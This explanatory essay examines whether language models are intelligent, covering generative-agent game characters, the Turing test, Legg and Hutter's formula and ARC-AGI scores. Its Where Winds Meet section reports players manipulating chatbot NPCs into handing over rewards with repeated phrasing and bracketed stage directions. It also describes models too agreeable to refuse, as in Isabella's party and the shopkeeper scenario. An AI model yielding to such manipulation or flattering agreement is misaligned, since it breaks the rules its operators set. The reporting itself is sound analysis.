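Conner also finds the comparison with Hawking unfair, because Hawking had a body and goals of his own. He takes people who think bodies matter to mean that intelligence involves responding to feedback from the world. Coding agents get some feedback of this kind when they run a program and read the error message, but it is much narrower than what a person gets from moving around. Daniel Story finds it inconsistent that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then call it a human-centred bias to include tasks that need a body. They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but then their conclusion depends on which tasks they count.

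Elisa Freschi disputes two more of Chen and colleagues' answers. They say that models' false statements are no worse a sign than humans' false memories, and Freschi replies that the models make completely different kinds of mistake. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you the limits of their knowledge, which fits what Marcus and his co-authors found about overconfidence. Chen and colleagues also argue that needing far more examples than a child doesn't make a model less intelligent, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. That is true of playing chess, but learning something new from a few examples is itself a cognitive task, and humans do it all the time.

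### What scores can settle

Scores can disprove a claim that a machine will never do something. In early 2026, a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* wrote that there was no evidence, and no reason to expect any, that language models could produce original proofs. The commenter argued that such models can only interpolate, or fill in the space between their training examples, but the prediction had failed by the end of the year.

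No result could count against the claim that the new proofs are very advanced interpolation unless its supporters say in advance which problems interpolation can't solve. Another commenter on the same blog points out that the term is also hard to apply to language models. They work with so many dimensions that nearly every new input lies outside the space between the training examples, so almost everything they do with new text counts as extrapolation.

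Scores are less useful when people disagree about how to make a fair comparison. One commenter notes that language models have far more data and energy than any person, and likens the comparison to timing a projectile from a huge cannon against a bird. This is a good reason not to infer that a model learns or thinks efficiently, but it doesn't affect whether the model can do the work. Others doubt that "a language model" is one thing that could be intelligent, because there is no natural boundary between one conversation with GPT-5 and another, or between GPT-5 and GPT-4. The same model can also perform very differently in different harnesses (the software it runs inside), which is a concrete example of this difficulty.

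The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* attributes much of the disagreement to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, so AI can have it in one sense and not in another. On that view, scores show which abilities a model has, such as mathematics at the highest level but a weaker grasp of simple pictures. Maudlin, in his lookup table argument, uses "intelligence" to mean the right kind of process. For him, the scores only show that there is something to explain, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out what it is.

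## Language models used as game characters

A more accurate answer is nearly always better in mathematics or freelance work, but game characters need to be believable and fun to play with. Since 2023, researchers and studios have used language models as game characters, so we can compare them with the scripts that have controlled such characters for decades.

### A town of 25 characters

For *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built a village called Smallville in the style of the game The Sims and used the language model then behind ChatGPT to control its 25 inhabitants. They wrote one paragraph about each character. John Lin, for example, is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife and son. At each step, the software gives the model a description of what the character can see, and the model produces a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez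 is checking her emails". Other software turns the sentence into changes in the village, and an ordinary pathfinding algorithm moves the character to the right place.

A character's experiences soon become too long to fit in the model's context. The software therefore saves what each character sees and does as short sentences in a list called the memory stream. Before each decision, it scores the memories and gives the model the best ones:

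score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each of a character's memories on recency, importance and relevance. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new memory, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's vector is to the vector for the current situation. The software rescales each of the three values so that the character's lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them up.

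Suppose Isabella needs help with a party and has only these three memories, with importance ratings of 1, 5 and 8:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty (just now) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Maria offered to help decorate (a day ago) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 1 | 2.04 |
| A friend's relationship ended (two days ago) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.20 |

The memory of Maria's offer scores highest, although it is neither the newest nor the most important.

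The software also has the model draw conclusions from memories, which Park and colleagues call reflection. This happens two or three times a day, when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. The model receives the latest 100 memories and suggests three questions they could answer. The software retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions and lists the memories that support them. When researchers asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, the version without reflection picked the neighbour he met most often, though they only passed each other. The version with reflection picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

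The third component is planning. Without it, the model would have Klaus eat lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. The model writes a rough plan for the day, splits it into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises it in response to events. Unlike the planner in F.E.A.R., the model has no list of preconditions to check, and a few characters walked into shops that had already closed.

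To test the components, Park and colleagues asked the characters questions, such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning. They then removed the components one at a time and asked again. They also paid online workers to answer in character. A hundred people ranked the answers by believability, and TrueSkill, a rating system similar to chess's Elo, turned the rankings into scores:

| Version | Believability score |
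|---|---|
| Complete system | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human workers | 22.95 |
| Without memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Memory of events made the largest difference, 4.43 points, while reflection added 3.01 and planning 1.24. The workers were not professional writers, and Park and colleagues intended them only as a check on basic competence, so the result doesn't show that the model writes better characters than a game studio would. The study also tested answers to interview questions, not whether the characters are fun to play with.

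Park and colleagues also let the village run for two game days. They gave Isabella the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and by the end 13 of the 25 characters knew about it. Five of the 12 she had invited came. In an ordinary game, somebody would have to script this for each character. But the characters made mistakes. Some began eating lunch in the bar, and one described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. They were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a professional networking event. Simulating the two days cost thousands of dollars and took several real days. Park and colleagues describe the characters as planning and remembering but call this a shorthand that doesn't imply human-like agency.

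Later simulations were larger. Luo and colleagues describe Project Sid, which put 500 characters into the building game Minecraft, and AgentSociety, which simulated more than 10,000 people outside games. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used two-hour interviews with real people to simulate them. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulations of 1,052 people matched their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would get about 68% right.

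### Buying a lantern from two shopkeepers

Suppose a game's shopkeeper sells a lantern for ten coins and the player has six.

If a dialogue tree runs the shopkeeper, the player sees a menu with options to buy the lantern, ask for a discount or leave. If the player tries to buy it with six coins, the game compares six with the price of ten and shows a line the writer prepared, such as "Come back when you have ten coins." Asking for a discount might take two coins off the price if the player has helped the shopkeeper before. The player can't offer to sweep the floor, because nobody wrote that option. But the writer has read every line the shopkeeper can say, and the lantern never sells for less than eight coins.

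If a language model runs the shopkeeper, the player can type an offer to pay six coins for a lantern and sweep the floor. The software sends the model a prompt with a description of the shopkeeper, the rules, the stock and prices, the player's coins and the conversation so far. The model returns a line of speech and an instruction to the game. It might have the shopkeeper laugh, point to a broom and cut the price to six. The conversation is much better, but if the game has no broom, the player gets a cheap lantern for a promise the game can't enforce. A programmer can prevent this with a rule that blocks any sale below eight coins, but then the model's shopkeeper also depends on a hand-written test.

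*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 research papers. In 33 of the systems, the model wrote its output in a fixed format, usually so that other software could read it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that uses such a format. In a scene about making friends, the model returns a reply and a number for how much the character's liking for the player has changed. Liking starts at 20, and the character agrees to become the player's partner at 100. The prompt suggests changes between −5 and 15, so reaching 100 takes at least six exchanges if the model stays within that range.

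### Keeping the behaviour tree

A character in a shooter has to react in a fraction of a second. *ROAR* (2026) tested models in shooter games that either waited for each answer or advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds. GPT-5.4's average score was 0.47 when the game waited, 0.26 at 250 milliseconds and 0.19 at 40. Its median answer took about 1.5 seconds, long enough for the fastest version of the game to advance 36 times. A small model, Gemma-4 E4B, typically answered in 65 milliseconds but scored only 0.08 even when the game waited.

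Developers therefore often combine the two methods. The language model chooses goals or lines of speech, and a behaviour tree carries out movement and combat. The Korean company KRAFTON did this in PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooter in which players fight until one person or squad is left. In June 2026, it began a two-week public test of PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that players can talk to. Its developers told NVIDIA, whose software they used, that models on remote servers often answered too slowly, so they chose a model with 2 billion parameters that runs on the player's own graphics card.

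When the player speaks, software turns the speech into text. The model requests the facts it needs from the game and receives a description such as "You are armed with M416, 24/30 bullets in the magazine." It writes a spoken reply and passes any order to the behaviour tree, which moves and aims without waiting for the model. KRAFTON limited the test to one map and one mode so that the model needed less information. The teammate keeps notes between matches. After one player asked it to look out for a particular rifle, it did so in later matches without being asked again.

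These reports come from the companies selling the product, and outsiders were less enthusiastic. TechRadar's writer was "not impressed so far", and tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live* notes that KRAFTON advises players to lower their graphics settings if replies feel delayed.

Hybrids divide the work in several ways:

- *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes a companion for a commercial shooter that also uses behaviour trees to act. A small, fast model handles orders along with a larger one, so that the system can process many of them quickly.
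- *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) has a language model read the state of the battle every five seconds and adjust the tactics of a squad that learned to fight by reinforcement learning.
- In *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025), the language model writes the behaviour tree itself, with small neural networks for some of the tasks.

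Mian and colleagues think hybrids are the clearest route to commercial use, but only two of their 42 papers tested one.

### Talking characters off script

Where Winds Meet, a martial-arts game from China's Everstone Studio, came out internationally in November 2025. That version reached 15 million players, according to The World of Chinese. Some of the game's characters are chatbots that players can type or speak to. One player convinced a character that she was pregnant with his child, according to OpenCritic's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Now Manipulating AI Chatbots*.

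Players soon found that they could also talk their way past small quests. Outlook Respawn reports that if a character asked for certain items, players could repeat its words back as a question until it handed over the reward. Others typed stage directions in brackets, for example that the missing treasure chest had been at the character's feet all along.

Spilled's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards* explains that language models learn to move conversations towards a resolution and avoid contradicting people. The game apparently had no separate check that the player had done the task. A scripted quest usually checks whether the item is in the player's bag, so nothing the player types can change the result. Smallville's Isabella showed the same weakness by accepting everyone's ideas for her party. Training a chatbot to be a pleasant assistant can make it a poor guard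 or shopkeeper, because those characters have to refuse people.

The damage in Where Winds Meet was small, because the rewards were minor and ordinary scripts still ran the main story and most characters. Some people enjoyed the results. In *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, De Meo praises the "hilarious interactions" the chatbots produce. An AI version of Darth Vader in the game Fortnite caused a more serious problem when it used slurs.

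### Cost and the writer's control

A dialogue tree costs almost nothing to run once it is written, but a studio pays for every reply from a model on a remote server. Mian and colleagues calculate that a million daily players with 50 exchanges each would produce 50 million requests a day. At a tenth of a US cent per request, that would cost $50,000 a day. Running the model on players' own machines avoids this bill, but those machines can only run smaller models. One mystery game in the review used a model with 3 billion parameters, which its developers found too weak to give the characters distinct personalities.

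Studios also can no longer check everything a character might say. They normally test a game's lines before release and submit the game for an age rating, but a model can produce different words each time and say almost anything. One team in the review reported that short descriptions of a character's personality couldn't cover every situation, and that the model filled the gaps with unintended violence. Models also contradict themselves within a session and lose track of the story between sessions. Only two of the 42 papers included a separate safeguard that ran during the game. Most relied on instructions in the prompt, which players can get the model to ignore.

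Another solution is to have the model write the dialogue before release. One system generated several versions of each line in different emotional tones, and a simple learning algorithm chose among them during play. Designers could approve every line in advance, and players got an answer in under a second. But players could no longer say whatever they liked, which was the main attraction of using a model.

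### Which characters players preferred

Hsu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They made two versions of a game about organising a campus festival, with the same story, tasks and graphics. In one, players chose from menus and characters gave scripted replies. In the other, players typed freely and GPT-4.1-mini wrote most of the replies. They randomly assigned 130 young adults to the two versions and had them rate the game afterwards:

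| Average rating | Scripted characters | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 |
| Sense of autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 |
| Ease of use | 6.10 | 5.41 |
| Trust | 5.85 | 5.47 |
| Effort of expressing themselves | 3.60 | 4.75 |
| Uncertainty about responses | 3.46 | 4.17 |

The difference in overall experience could have been due to chance, but the other five differences were statistically significant. Players of the language-model version felt freer but found the game harder to use and trusted the characters less.

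The language-model version took more mental effort in all seven tasks. The gap was largest when players designed a promotional picture (5.14 against 3.04) and smallest when they looked for a missing key (5.57 against 5.20). Players thought free typing was best suited to casual chat and making friends, and least suited to placing boxes with a partner, mainly because a few fixed commands were enough for that task.

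The study changed two things at once, since one group typed to a model and the other chose from menus with scripted replies. Some of the extra effort probably came from typing. Players might trust a stronger model more, but typing would be no easier. Few other studies can resolve this, because only seven of the papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed used scripted dialogue or fixed characters as a comparison, and 16 had no comparison.

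### Why a more capable program can make a worse character

A language model can answer far more of what players say than any dialogue tree can, yet it may still do the character's job worse. Players need to be able to predict a guard well enough to plan a way past him, and Isla wanted Halo's players to be able to guess an enemy's reasons. Characters also must not reveal information the player hasn't earned, a requirement listed in *AI Agent Systems* (2026). A scripted informant can't give away a secret early unless the writer made a mistake, but a player may be able to coax a secret out of a model that has it in its prompt.

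Players can exploit predictable characters too. Pac-Man players memorised whole routes past the ghosts, but finding and practising those routes was part of playing the game, whereas a player who gets past a chatbot character by typing that a quest is finished skips the game. A chatbot that is bad at guarding a door may still be good at mathematics, so its failure as a guard is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

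The balance changes when a game is about conversation. In Retail Mage, players work in a magic shop and can try almost anything to please a customer, such as tearing a page from a book to write a note. The studio's cofounder told Fortune (2024) that generative AI could make a game's world respond to players' own ideas. In August 2026, Haddick reported that the publisher Koei Tecmo was turning Ryza, one of the most popular protagonists in its Atelier series of role-playing games, into a chatbot companion whose only function is conversation.

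## Definitions of intelligence applied to each kind of program

How well a chatbot or a scripted character plays a guard in a game may not show whether it is intelligent, so we need a definition of intelligence to decide. Bender thinks the idea is too ill-defined to build on, but researchers have proposed definitions for decades. We can treat each definition as a test and apply it to four programs: a Pac-Man ghost, a minimax chess program such as Deep Blue, AlphaZero, and a current language model that can use tools.

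### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence. In 1950 he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then says which is the person. If the interrogator mistakes the machine for the person half the time, the two are indistinguishable. Turing predicted only that, by the end of the century, an average interrogator would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes.

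Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with four programs. Each interrogator held two five-minute conversations at once, one with another participant and one with a program, and then judged which was the human. Two separate groups of people played 1,023 games in all. In some games, the language model had instructions to play a particular kind of person. The scores without such a persona come from UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*:

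| Program | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, served as a check on the interrogators. They picked it as the human in 23% of the games, compared with the half expected from guessing, so they could usually recognise a weak program. Still, a program with only a few dozen keywords and some stock phrases fooled them in the remaining games. ELIZA had done even better in an earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where it beat GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4 that had different instructions. These results give some support to the view that the game is not a sensitive test of intelligence.

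If the game measured how closely a machine resembles a person, even a perfect imitation would win only about half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time and the real humans 27%, so it must have matched the interrogators' idea of how a human types better than the humans did. Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. The effect of the persona supports them, because GPT-4.5 scored 36% without it, even though its parameters, and so its knowledge, were the same. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that would take.

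Turing test results also depend on the rules. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit. Only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a human, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain the positive results in other studies. But GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so the experiment doesn't show how a stronger model with a good persona would do in a long conversation.

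Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that the Turing test is a family of similar tests, and that we should ask whether a system passes many of them with many judges. He distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have a friendly chat and notice nothing odd, from "incredulous" ones, who know what to look for and probe aggressively. Language models pass with the general public but have generally not passed with expert judges. The public judges them all the time. For example, someone who accepts the AI-written answer at the top of a Google search has in effect treated it as a knowledgeable person's reply.

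Rapaport thinks that whether a machine is judged intelligent depends on the judge as well as the machine. He describes a user who pretended to be Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA. The program happened to repeat an earlier sentence at a point where the repetition suggested a new way of thinking about the play, and the user was impressed. Rapaport thinks we learn more about the user than about ELIZA from this exchange. Turing made a related point in 1948, when he wrote that one person might regard an object as intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, would not. This description of the AI effect predates Weizenbaum's.

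Rapaport concludes that whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, and that neither settles whether we should trust its answers. He may be right about how people will come to use the word. But being good at small talk is little evidence that GPT-4.5 can reason.

The ghost, the minimax program and AlphaZero all fail the imitation game because they can't converse. AlphaZero could answer one of Turing's own sample questions, a chess problem, if someone translated it into a board position. It would still do worse in the game than ELIZA, so the game doesn't measure skill in general.

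### Tasks that take intelligence in people

Marvin Minsky defined AI as the study of how to get machines to do "things that would require intelligence if done by people". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, count this among the earliest definitions. To apply it to a program, we ask whether a person would need intelligence to do the same task. The answer is yes or no, and it doesn't depend on how the program does the task.

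People need intelligence to play chess, so the minimax program and AlphaZero both pass. So does a language model that writes software or summarises a contract. The ghost Blinky is a borderline case, because following a moving target through a maze takes a person a little intelligence, but a small child could do it. A pocket calculator also passes, since long division takes people mental effort.

The AI effect doesn't undermine Minsky's definition, which depends on whether people need intelligence to do a task. People still need intelligence to play chess, so a chess program meets the definition however mechanical its method is.

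Dhar and colleagues object that the definition leaves open what intelligence is. This would be a serious fault in a test of whether a machine is intelligent, but Minsky was describing a research field, and researchers only need to recognise the tasks they work on. By his definition, all four programs are products of AI, but this does not make any of them intelligent.

### Achieving goals

John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of answers for general readers, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses a similar idea to judge how a program acts. It defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent chooses the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure,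 given what it has perceived and already knows, so a sensible decision that turns out badly still counts as rational.

How well the Pac-Man ghosts do depends on the performance measure chosen for them. If the measure is how quickly they catch Pac-Man, they do badly, because they ignore walls further ahead and Clyde turns back when he gets close. If it is how much the player enjoys the game, which is what Iwatani cared about, they do very well, though they can't perceive whether the player is enjoying it. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning, and a ghost relies entirely on its designers' knowledge.

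Game-playing programs fit the definition more easily because winning is an obvious measure of success. A noughts-and-crosses program that searches to the end of the game is perfectly rational against an opponent who also plays well. Deep Blue was rational as far as it could look ahead, and relied on its evaluation formula beyond that. AlphaZero matches the textbook definition almost exactly, since its network estimates the expected result of the game and its search uses that estimate to choose moves.

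A language model has no single measure of success, because its training used several and, when people use it, their requests set the goal. A coding agent that keeps trying to fix a bug is clearly pursuing a goal, even when it fails.

All four programs therefore meet McCarthy's definition to some degree. So does a thermostat, which perceives the temperature and switches the heating on or off to reach the one its owner set. McCarthy accepted this sort of consequence, and argued in 1979 that it can be reasonable to ascribe simple beliefs to a thermostat. He thought intelligence came in many kinds and degrees. His definition gives no way to compare a program that achieves one goal perfectly with one that achieves many goals fairly well.

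### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for making that comparison in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the Daily Nous post about the Nature article, calls their paper the best case anyone has made for a universal kind of intelligence. The formula is:

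Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Σ means we add up the results for every environment a computer could produce. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which keeps the infinite sum from exceeding 1.

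Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5. A specialist is perfect in the third and earns nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns half the possible reward everywhere:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 = 0.03125 | 1 | 0.5 |
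| **Total score** | | | **0.031** | **0.203** |

The specialist scores 1 × 0.03125 = 0.031, and the generalist scores 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125) = 0.203, more than six times as much. But another specialist, perfect in the first environment and useless in the others, would score 0.25, more than the generalist. Breadth raises a program's score under this formula, but success in simple environments matters even more.

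Playing chess perfectly would add almost nothing to the score. Even if someone could fit the rules of chess and a competent opponent into 1,000 bits, the weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Nearly all of the score comes from much simpler environments, which AlphaZero and Deep Blue can't deal with at all unless someone first connects them up. A ghost would also need connecting, for example by matching its four directions to four buttons. It would then press the buttons according to its old rules and earn a reward only when those rules happened to suit the environment.

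A language model can act in many of these environments if they are described in text. For example, given text that lists four buttons and reports the reward after each press, it can use in-context learning to try the buttons, find the one that gives a reward and keep pressing it. It should therefore score far higher than the other three programs.

Nobody can calculate the actual score, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language. In a language with a single short command for "play chess", chess would be one of the simplest environments and AlphaZero would score much higher.

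*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects that proposals for universal intelligence present a choice of values as if it were purely technical. Calling someone intelligent implies a judgement about which abilities are desirable. For example, the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula make success in a trivial guessing game count for vastly more than success at medicine. Legg and Hutter based the weights on the old principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. That principle is sensible for an agent that knows nothing about the world it will face, but it is a poor guide to which abilities people care about.

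The formula also doesn't account for how the agent earned its rewards or how much computation it used, so Block's table of conversations, extended to every environment, would score close to the maximum. Easwaran suggests that speed should count, because a universal computer can run any other computer's program, but usually much more slowly, and so could be much less intelligent.

### Learning new skills efficiently

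In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were from the old ones.

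AlphaZero does badly on this test. It played 44 million training games of chess, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years. After training, it stops learning. The minimax program never learns anything, and its skill comes from the people who wrote its formula. The ghost hasn't acquired any skill either.

To measure this kind of efficiency, Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. For example, the rule might be to turn the largest shape red. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so extra knowledge should give little advantage. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

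The ARC-AGI test now has three versions. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) put the best models close to the human level on the first, ARC-AGI-1, though they needed roughly 20 to 40 times as much effort as people. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in that year's contest, where programs run on limited hardware without internet access, solved 24%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the researcher Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the main prize. Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

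Search programs can also attempt ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents one that has no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each example input into its output, then applies that program to the new grid. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Unlike Deep Blue, which searched only for moves, a program designed to search for rules can therefore learn new ones from a few examples.

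### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small video games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to press keys to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve every game. The organisers keep some games hidden so that programs can't memorise them (ARC Prize, 2026).

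The best models at its release scored between 0.10% and 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test. *Tycho* (2026) and Faisal give the later scores, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for that model:

| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
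| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other kind of software also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and shortens long conversations to fit in the context. On the same setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved and 54.8% on the standard software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it kept its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard software.

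It isn't clear which score is fairer. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, which supports using the higher score. ARC Prize uses the standard software to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it keeps software designed for a particular kind of task off its official leaderboard because good results may reflect the designers' understanding of the task. But software that only preserves a model's reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, so the higher scores seem a reasonable measure of what the model can learn in use.

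By ARC Prize's definition, a system is AGI if it can learn everything that people can learn and is just as efficient at learning it. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of its levels. It turned what it saw into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its actions. Six months earlier, one could have used this test as good evidence that language models couldn't learn anything new.

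Actions are only one of the resources a program uses. Running GPT-6 Astra through the test cost $26,098 on the standard software and $18,817 on the setting that scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats cost as part of the result, on the ground that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. A language model has also been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before it plays its first game. Chollet's definition takes prior experience into account, but the test has no way to subtract it. The games are instead designed to be unlike anything in the training data, so that this experience doesn't help. A sceptic can reply that a model trained on that much text has probably encountered something similar to almost any small game.

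Dhar and colleagues doubt that the puzzles measure anything useful. When they compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with how much people liked their answers, the rankings differed considerably. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that ARC has become another leaderboard that companies compete to top. Both are good reasons not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but they don't count against Chollet's definition, since a quick learner need not be a pleasant or knowledgeable assistant.

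### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has defended another definition based on learning since the 1990s. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and has to stay open to problems and information that its designers didn't anticipate. Wang's test is based on how a system works, not on its skill, and gives no score. A system could therefore be intelligent and still do most things badly, as a baby does.

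The ghost and the minimax program both work under limits, and the ghost always moves on time, but neither adapts, so neither is intelligent in Wang's sense. A chess program also has complete knowledge of the rules and the position, and never faces a new kind of problem. AlphaZero has all the rules from the start and adapts during training, when it doesn't yet know which moves are good, but the finished program plays by what it has already learned.

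Language models are harder to classify. They have to respond to almost any request, often with incomplete information and limited time, so they meet the condition of openness better than any earlier program. Their parameters don't change in use, so on a strict reading they don't adapt. On a looser reading, they adapt through their context, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but they lose what they learned when the context ends.

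The software around a model can make some of this learning last. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests a guess about a game's rules with a few actions at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which remain when the context runs out. The model's parameters don't change during the test games. The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard, using an openly available model on a single graphics card.

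Whether a file counts as learning is a smaller version of the Chinese room problem. We would normally say that a person with a poor memory who gets better at a job by using a good notebook has learned the job. Wang's definition supports a similar answer for the model and its files together, if the system keeps using and correcting them. It gives less support to calling the model alone intelligent.

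### Measuring generality instead

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They argue that people who test models for intelligence usually combine three assumptions: that a good system handles many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and that a real property called intelligence explains the results. They keep only the first. Their example is three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot on all three sports. Another assumes that handball and badminton are enough, so the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", which doesn't exist because the three sports make conflicting demands. The example is more an illustration than a proof, since it assumes that no such ability exists.

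Their basic measure is a model's average performance across tasks:

E(M) = Σ Q(t) × f(M, t)

Here f is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the weight given to each task, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose there are ten equally weighted tasks and one of them is chess. AlphaZero scores 1 at chess and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1. A language model that averages 0.6 across the ten tasks scores higher than AlphaZero, though AlphaZero would score higher if chess were the only task.

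This is Legg and Hutter's formula with the weights left open, since weights proportional to 2^(−K) give the same ranking. In the toy case with three environments, equal weights would give the generalist 0.5 and any specialist in one environment 0.33, so the specialist in the simplest environment would no longer score highest. Leaving the weights open makes the measure usable and lets people argue about which tasks matter in actual work.

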